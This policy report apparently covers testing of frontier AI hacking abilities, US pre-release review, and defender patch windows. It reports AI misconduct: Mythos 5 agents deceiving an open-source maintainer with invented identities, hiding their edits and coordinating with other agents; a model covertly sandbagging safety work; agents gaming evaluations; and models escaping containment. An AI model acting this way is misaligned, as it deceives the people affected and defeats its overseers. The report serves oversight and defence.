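A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. On the scale that CAISSI published, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving any given task.

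The lag indicates how long defenders have before anyone can download abilities that only a few American companies now control. But CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so mathematics counted as much as hacking. AISI looked at hacking alone and found a shorter lag. In work published in the summer of 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An official planning how quickly hospitals must repair their software should use the hacking estimate.

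### Agents in simulated networks

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology, because evaluators can build a safe copy of the target. The simplest tasks are puzzles in which an agent must break into one program and retrieve hidden text. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 of these. More ambitious tests use a cyber range, a simulated network modelled on a real organisation's systems, where the agent must take many steps to reach a goal such as finding a protected file.

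AISI found a significant improvement on such multi-step attacks when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulations. AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up.

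Other evaluators test a single stage of an attack. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack from it. To carry out a whole attack, a model would also have to find flaws and move through a network, so a high score on ExploitBench is a warning sign but does not prove that the model can do all of this.

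The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI had already judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, in an assessment published on 17 September.

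These tests measured what GLM-5.3 can do when its safeguards don't stop it. Judging the risk also requires knowing how easily an ordinary user can get past those safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques did so between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models with their safeguards on. Anthropic published this work and competes with Z.ai, so a repeat by a government tester would be more convincing. But the exact figure hardly matters for an open-weight model, since a user who has the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

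A simulated network can make an attack look easier than it is. It may lack staff who would notice an intruder, or the unusual, poorly documented equipment that slows down human attackers. It can also make an attack look harder, because a real organisation may have security weaknesses that the simulation's engineers did not think to include.

### What a run of failures proves

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model's success on a test establishes a lower bound on what it can do. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed on those attempts under those conditions.

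Suppose evaluators give a model the same kind of hacking task 60 times and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt were 5%, and the attempts were independent, the chance of 60 straight failures would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The evaluators can therefore rule out success rates above roughly 5% at the customary 95% level of confidence, but they can't rule out a lower rate such as 3%. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the 3/n rule, which says that after n attempts without a success, the limit is about 3 divided by n, here 3/60, or 5%.

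An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A model can therefore have no successes in a test and still be almost certain to succeed for an attacker who keeps trying.

The 5% is the highest rate that the test did not rule out, and the true rate could be zero. This gives officials a reason to ask for more runs rather than assume the worst. How many they need depends on how much assurance they want. To show that the chance of even one success in 50 attempts is below 10%, evaluators would have to see about 1,400 failures in a row. That may be feasible for a short hacking puzzle that a computer can score, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial.

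How much repeated attempts help an attacker depends on the threat. Someone attacking software can run a model against thousands of targets overnight and needs only one success, but each attempt to make a pathogen takes weeks of work, uses up materials and risks getting caught. AsiaOne reports what GLM-5.3 "completed at least once", which for hacking is closer to what an attacker cares about than an average success rate. Readers also need to know how many attempts the model had.

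The 92% figure assumes that attempts are independent. It is too high if the model fails every attempt because it lacks one essential piece of knowledge, and too low if an attacker studies each failure and changes the approach.

The formula also covers only tasks like those in the test. A NIST publication on statistics, summarised by Executive Gov, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which can differ and require different calculations. Officials nearly always care about the wider population, because real attackers will not choose the exact puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond.

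Evaluators can support a limited claim, for instance that a model with specific tools and a fixed budget probably succeeds at a particular kind of task less than 5% of the time. AISI has published a template for building such findings into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The template covers "inability" arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. The strongest models are now too good at hacking for this argument to work, so the case for releasing them has to rest on filters, vetting and other safeguards, which evaluators also have to test.

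### How a test can mislead

All these statistics depend on the test having measured the right thing. NIST has acknowledged that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. Its draft guide to automated tests, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is meant to make evaluations more consistent, but evaluators may ignore it.

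Evaluators most often miss a danger because of weak elicitation, meaning that they fail to draw out everything a model can do. They usually cap the computing that an agent may use on a task. AISI found that raising the cap changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve and even how fast the field seemed to be advancing. On each of its hacking puzzles, CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 a weighted total of one million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. A well-funded attacker can allow far more. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. Even so, it notes that its scores on one popular programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, software and budgets.

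A model's score can also overstate its abilities. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. An agent that stumbles on the answer, or finds a flaw in the scoring, gets credit for an attack it never carried out. To catch this, evaluators have to read records of what the agent did, which is slow when there are thousands of pages, and AISI has built software to help.

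As in the loss-of-control scenario, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI tested how much an open-source agent called OpenClaw could learn about its surroundings, placing it in a closed test environment and taking steps to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. The experiment shows that hiding a test is difficult, but not that the agent would have used what it learned to change its score.

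A model might also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. Those tasks were not dangerous-capability evaluations, but similar behaviour in an evaluation would make a dangerous model look weak. AISI has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. If evaluators cannot detect it reliably, they cannot rely on the 3/n rule, because extra runs do not help when a model fails deliberately.

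Tests become less useful as models improve. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI compared four models, and all of them scored at least 90% on all three mathematics benchmarks, so the scores barely distinguished them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks also no longer provide useful information. A harder group of tasks still separates newer models from older ones, and recent gains are concentrated there. Researchers think these harder tasks are the most relevant to real danger, so an average over the whole benchmark would hide the gains that officials most need to see.

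Finally, a model can change after the test. Its developer may connect it to new tools or loosen its filters, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. AISI reported in October that removing dangerous data before training worked as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that the safeguard might not survive additional training. An evaluation therefore applies only to the version and set-up tested. Developers could repeat it after each major change to a closed model. With open weights, evaluators would have to anticipate how users might change the model, because they will never see most of the altered versions.

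### When testing endangers the public

Good elicitation requires evaluators to remove safeguards and supply powerful tools. In July 2026, doing so put members of the public at risk. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges in which seven models made a total of 122 runs. To measure what the models could do for a capable attacker, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

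In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

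The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. On 28 July, the AISI security team's general monitoring picked up data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

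Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions. This does not establish the model's general rate of misconduct, because the runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI also says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

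AISI attributes much of the misbehaviour to the test. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it had to exceed the intended limits to succeed. The instructions also did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI thought models with safety training would not need to be told. These errors do not fully explain the results, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real. It plans an outside review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

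AISI had given these agents internet access, whereas the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face the same month had to escape containment first. Together, the two cases show that evaluators cannot rely on a model's restraint when it has internet access, or on containment that nobody has checked.

AISI paused its most dangerous hacking evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most testing. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and that access is more tightly controlled. Real-time monitoring can flag or block actions outside an evaluation's limits. AISI also reviews the design of its tests, including whether an agent can solve the task in the intended way.

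The US government gave similar advice two weeks later, in the same guidance that defines a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends giving agents access only to what they need, ideally through a list of approved network addresses and a monitored gateway. Evaluators should use machines that they discard after one test, limit communication between agents and have a way to shut an agent down quickly. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The guidance is voluntary, so a private laboratory can ignore it when testing a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

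Under the guidance, evaluators should also state an agent's limits clearly, which AISI had not done. This is sensible but not sufficient, because Irregular found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. The technical barriers therefore have to hold even when an agent ignores its limits.

Making testing safer can interrupt it. AISI's pause lasted about two months, and Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, according to WDEZ. Developers kept releasing models in the meantime. GLM-5.3 came out in August, during AISI's pause, and CAISSI assessed it in September. Because the government had more than one capable tester, officials could still get new models assessed when one tester halted its work. Tighter network controls may also lower models' scores by restricting internet access that a real attacker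 would have. Evaluators will need to account for this when they report that a model failed.

Simulations let evaluators test models without putting outsiders at risk. In late September AISI used a simulation to test whether models would attempt unsanctioned attacks through shared software, as Mythos 5 had done outside one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the company's earlier models. Simulation is only a partial solution, because the model must not recognise it, and the OpenClaw experiment showed how hard that is to achieve.

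## How the government reviews models before release

The June 2026 order sets up a voluntary process in which officials test a model's hacking abilities before release, so that there is time to act on the results. The head of an intelligence agency decides whether the model is capable enough to need special handling. If it is, the government gets access first, then selected defenders, then everyone else.

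### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to build this process. It assigned two tasks to the officials in charge: the Treasury secretary, the director of CISA, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

The first was to develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and military officials. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

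The second task was to design a framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model they are developing counts as covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Developers can also work with the government to choose trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early, mainly to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public. The order sets no minimum time for the partners to use the model before it goes on general sale. A longer government review therefore has a downside for security, because the hospitals and banks among the partners have to wait longer for the model while other developers catch up. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, so a full 30-day review could use up a seventh to a quarter of the defenders' lead.

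The main dispute was over how long the review should last. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, that draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. BGR found few other substantive changes from that draft.

Section 3 ends with a rule that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Agencies therefore cannot turn the framework into a licensing system on the order's authority alone. The order expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws.

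### One model's path through the process

A company finishing a closed model that is much better than its predecessor at breaking into networks can choose whether to contact the government. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model is near the threshold, because the criteria are classified.

If the company comes forward, officials run the benchmark. The order does not specify which officials run it, how long they may take, or whether the company should supply a version without safeguards. Testers need such a version to see everything the model can do, but the company can refuse to supply one or withdraw from the review. The NSA director then decides whether the model is covered, with no deadline and no procedure for appeal. If the model falls below the threshold, the process ends, even if the model is dangerous in some other way.

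If the director designates the model, the company still does not have to do anything. It may refuse the government access or grant only a week, since the order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. The order calls for rules to protect the company's secrets while officials have the model, but leaves the details to the agencies. It also does not specify what officials should do with their access, so they could run further tests, look for flaws in government systems, or both.

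Suppose that in the second week the testers discover that the model can take over a simulated hospital network without help, and that its safeguards are easy to get around. The order does not name anyone for the testers to alert, require the company to delay the release, or assign anyone to judge whether better safeguards would be enough. Officials could ask the company to wait, and the company could refuse. They could also warn hospitals, but the confidentiality rules might limit what they can reveal. In Wasil and colleagues' terms, the order helps with detection but leaves officials to improvise escalation and response.

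A company is free to refuse a review, but officials might then turn to another law. They used export controls on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), part of the nonprofit's lawsuit for records of the review, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Other companies may cooperate with reviews because they fear a similar directive.

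If the release goes ahead, the company and the government choose the trusted partners together. Their choices are meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no selection criteria, number of partners or way to settle disagreements. The company can decline this step and pick its own early users, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

The company alone sets the date of general release. It could release the model to the public on the same day it gives it to its partners without breaching the order. The order also doesn't provide for a second review if the company later connects the model to new tools or loosens its filters.

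### The framework in practice

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with invited companies the next day but did not publish it. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people briefed on that meeting.

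Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the review. The framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

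Testing a nearly finished model is a sensible way to judge what customers will get, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and it will have a launch date it wants to meet. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent that incident.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, although the order makes no such exception. Officials said they might include these models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because a check before release matters most when nobody can recall the weights afterward, but it does less damage while the most capable models are closed. Even if it covered open-weight models, an American review would do little about Chinese ones, whose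 developers are unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

Participation is also hard to establish. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Meta seems to have joined later than some of the others. In June, the White House was still urging it to sign an agreement to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Attending a briefing or agreeing to take part does not prove that a company has submitted any particular model. Companies that were not invited may stay out because they know too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

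The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it (Gold (2026), *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The government also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month over the group's lawsuit, but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

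On 30 October the government gave Protect Democracy an index of 30 records that it was withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index. Two of the records are the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a draft executive order that the government cites on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

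These messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework, and they continued afterwards. The last message was sent two days after the parties narrowed the records request, so the series may end there because of when officials searched, not because the approvals stopped. The government says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential customer lists it received. This suggests that developers propose partners from among their customers and the government approves them.

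The index does not show which models went through the review, how long officials had them, or whether a test result has ever led a company to delay a release or strengthen a safeguard. The approvals show that the part of the process that distributes models to defenders is running, but there is no comparable public evidence that the tests have made any release safer.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, might have supplied some of that evidence. But officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. It has since published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, which the framework does not cover.

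### Who sets the standard and who applies it

The order gives the NSA director the final say on both the threshold and which models meet it. This is the main complaint in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which argues that no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmark misses an important ability, defenders get no head start before the model goes on sale, and nobody outside the government would know that the NSA had tested the model and judged it safe enough.

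The NSA is a good choice for the job because its long experience of breaking into foreign networks and defending American ones lets it judge what a real attacker would find useful. It needs to keep its benchmark secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers could learn which techniques worry the government. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, criticises the secrecy of the framework but told Mitchell there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark.

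The order also requires the director to consult other officials, which offers some protection against error. But they all work for the same administration, and none has a veto. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants the work in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would be easier for Congress and the public to scrutinise, but it would still need the NSA's knowledge of hacking.

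The Federation of American Scientists would have outside assessors evaluate models but leave the final decision to government officials, as in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are independently run and do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

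These centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. Those the Federation of American Scientists names work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to embarrass an important client. They could still catch technical errors, such as a computing budget too small to show what a model can do, but would be less able to resist political pressure over which company's model to designate.

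According to the proposal, an extra assessor takes time and money, but the burden is manageable because the centres already have the contracts, buildings and staff. These make the programme quicker to start, but each assessment still takes time. Suppose an assessor needs ten days. If those days come out of the 30, officials have only 20 left for everything else. If they come before the 30 begin, the company may have to wait up to 40 days before giving the model to its partners. Some in the industry wanted the whole review to take no more than 14 days, and because it is voluntary, each added day gives a company another reason not to take part.

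The centres could limit the delay by testing at the same time as the NSA. They could also check the benchmark between releases for missing abilities and scoring errors, and then assess only models close to the threshold. Most releases would not be delayed, and the check would still cover the mistakes that matter most.

### Who gets early access

Early access to models can help defenders, but it can also give companies a commercial advantage. Ropes & Gray warns that the framework may create a tiered system in which some companies regularly get the best models first. Protect Democracy worries that officials could reward favoured companies or countries, and notes that independent open-source developers seem to have no way to become partners. Leaving them out would also be a security problem, because large companies and governments rely on open-source software that a few volunteers may maintain.

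The government can argue for keeping the partners' names secret. A published list would show foreign intelligence services and criminals which organisations have access to a powerful model, and some of those organisations may be easier to break into than the developer. But this does not justify keeping the selection criteria secret. The government could publish a rule that partners must operate critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software, and must meet a stated security standard, without revealing which organisations had qualified.

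The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish such criteria based on what an organisation does. Applicants could then see why they did not qualify, and Congress could check whether the choices followed the criteria. The criteria would also have to specify whether foreign governments can qualify, which was still unclear to outsiders after the August meeting.

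Without the government's involvement, developers would choose the partners alone. They know their customers well but have a commercial reason to favour the largest, and a rural hospital may matter more to public safety than to a developer's revenue. Officials could correct for this, but only by adding organisations that the developers left out. If they only approve names from the developers' customer lists, as the index suggests, they may reproduce the developers' preferences.

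### Dangers outside the review

The benchmark measures only hacking. A model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or evaded its developer's control. The framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", which might allow a wider reading, but under the order, only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is covered.

The narrow scope has some logic, because testers can measure hacking quickly in a simulated network, whereas the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, longer than the 30 days available. The government could still use shorter biology tests to decide which models need closer study, and begin long trials earlier in development. Separate agreements may fill part of the gap. In May, the Commerce Department arranged to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps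 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But officials have set no threshold for biology or loss of control, so they have not committed to treating any result in those areas as serious.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers some of what the June order leaves out, but it relies on the companies to check themselves. The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which AI Now lists as a participant in the August framework, did not sign.

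Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that the model does not hack other systems in unintended ways.
- **Internal checks.** A company team verifies that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
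- **Outside audits.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers more dangers than the June order and applies from training onwards, so it could catch a problem long before a model is ready for release. But the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to send those reports to the government or to hold back a model that fails an audit. An official could therefore have access to a model for 30 days and never learn that the company's auditor had found its controls inadequate.

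The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated the accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord's text says that laws or regulations may eventually follow.

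A public promise can still put some pressure on a company, because customers, investors and employees can ask whether it has kept its word. According to Political Wire, the companies agreed with the task force on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Those groups can check whether the companies did so, but they will find it harder to judge the quality of an audit they cannot read. The accord also sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor's advice.

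## Strengthening defences before dangerous capabilities spread

A review before release can delay a dangerous capability, but the capability rarely stays with its first developer for long. It usually appears first in one or two closed models, whose developers can filter requests and choose their customers. Months later, a cheaper or open-weight model can do the same thing without those restrictions. In the meantime, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can limit the damage by repairing software, tightening checks on DNA orders or stocking up on masks.

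### The window for adaptation

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems companies build and who can use them gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They urged governments to also reduce the harm that a capability does once people have it. How much a government can achieve depends on the time between a developer telling it about a dangerous capability and malicious or irresponsible people getting hold of that capability, a point that *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) credits to Pilz and colleagues (2024).

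The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. She argues that training the most advanced models gets more expensive every year, so only a few companies can do it and a government can keep track of them. But reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper, so a government that wants to keep people from ever using AI to attack the power grid must watch more and more people and machines. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until the government has to scrutinize anyone with a large plot of land.

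*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion. Export controls and limits on cloud computing delay the spread of a capability by raising the cost of acquiring it, but as costs fall, more people find it worth acquiring. Sytsma recommends using the delay to strengthen defences and control the other things an attacker needs, which may remain scarce after the models are widely available.

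Toner still favours some restrictions, because delaying an open release gives defenders more time to prepare. Uplift trials also give them more time by showing earlier which capabilities are coming. But defenders get this time only if the capability appears in a guarded model first. They would get no warning if someone discovered a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

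### How long the window lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in the summer of 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October, after the research organisation scored GLM-5.3. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months across capabilities in general. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on private ones but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because some developers train their models to do well on public tests.

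Six months is a fair central estimate of how long dangerous hacking capabilities will take to spread. Four months is a safer assumption for planning, because a hospital loses less by repairing its software too early than too late.

These figures describe past models, and AISI warns that they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the lag held at six or seven months, defenders had until October or November before open-weight models caught up.

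Attacks also become cheaper. A long run in one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one run with Opus 4.5.

Developers of open-weight models can give defenders a little more time by delaying the release of the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to warn people, but most of them could not repair anything in that time.

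### A bank and a rural hospital

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and an open-weight model will match it 120 days later, whatever the developer does. The government reviews the closed model for 30 days before trusted partners get access. A large bank is one of those partners, but a rural hospital has to wait for its software suppliers to search for flaws.

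| Illustrative days | Large bank | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Lag before an open-weight model catches up** | 120 | 120 |
| **Government review** | −30 | −30 |
| **Finding the flaws** | −10 | −45 |
| **Writing and testing fixes** | −10 | −30 |
| **Installing fixes** | −5 | −43 |
| **Days to spare** | 65 | −28 |

The lag is the short end of AISI's range, and 30 days is the longest review the June 2026 order allows. The hospital's 43 days for installation is the median time organisations took to fully patch a flaw, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's account of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. The other figures are assumptions.

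The bank needs only 25 days for its own work, so even a 30-day head start would be enough. The hospital needs 118 days, so with a 30-day review it finishes in time only if the lag is at least 148 days, or just under five months. Nobody knows the lag precisely, and 148 days is well within AISI's range, so the hospital might not finish in time.

Abolishing the review would save the hospital 30 days. Giving the hospital's suppliers the model on the same day as the bank could save 35 days, if they found the flaws as quickly as the bank does. Who gets early access can therefore matter as much as how long officials keep the model.

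The hospital is probably worse off than the table shows. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited by attackers, down from 38% the year before. A small hospital with old equipment may never fix them all.

Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. By October the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do similar work. Epoch AI reports that, for six Firefox releases, the model turned fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into attacks that needed a single click from the victim. Each cost roughly $1,000. The hospital is therefore at risk throughout the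 43 days it takes to install the fix, even if the next open-weight model is months away.

A well-staffed defender can fix security bugs very quickly. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better models and Mozilla's improved methods for directing them. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, but this protects them less if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the fix.

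### Federal deadlines for repairs

Section 2 of the June 2026 order is the government's main attempt to strengthen defences against hacking before dangerous AI capabilities spread. It gave the military and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise defending their networks. By the same deadline, CISA had to issue binding directives for civilian agencies, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The section also covers defensive tools for small organisations, a search for grant money and hiring more cybersecurity specialists.

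CISA issued its directive on 10 June, eight days after Trump signed the order. The agency's notice, CISA (2026), cites the shrinking time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. It does not mention the order, so CISA had probably started work on the directive beforehand.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains how it works. Agencies ask four questions about each flaw:

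- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those already exploited?
- Could an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

The answers set a deadline of 3 to 60 days, and the least urgent repairs can wait for the next major upgrade. For the most serious flaws, agencies have three calendar days to fix the system, disable it or take it off the internet, as Satter reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (2026). In some cases they must also check whether someone has already broken in.

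Letting agencies postpone minor fixes is as important as speeding up urgent ones, because few organisations can fix everything. Being able to disconnect a system also helps when no patch exists, although a hospital can't always switch off a machine that patients depend on.

CISA set such a short deadline when it gave agencies until Thursday, October 29, to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, but the extent of the damage was unclear, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

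The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. Contractors may have to follow it if their contracts say so, and FedRAMP (2026) is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December for the cloud services it approves. CISA encourages everyone else to follow the directive, but a private hospital or water company is not required to.

### The clearinghouse

When many organisations use AI to scan the same software, they find many of the same flaws, and the software's maintainers have to spend time on every report. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, is meant to reduce this duplicated work. The administration announced it on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline, and said it was already operating.

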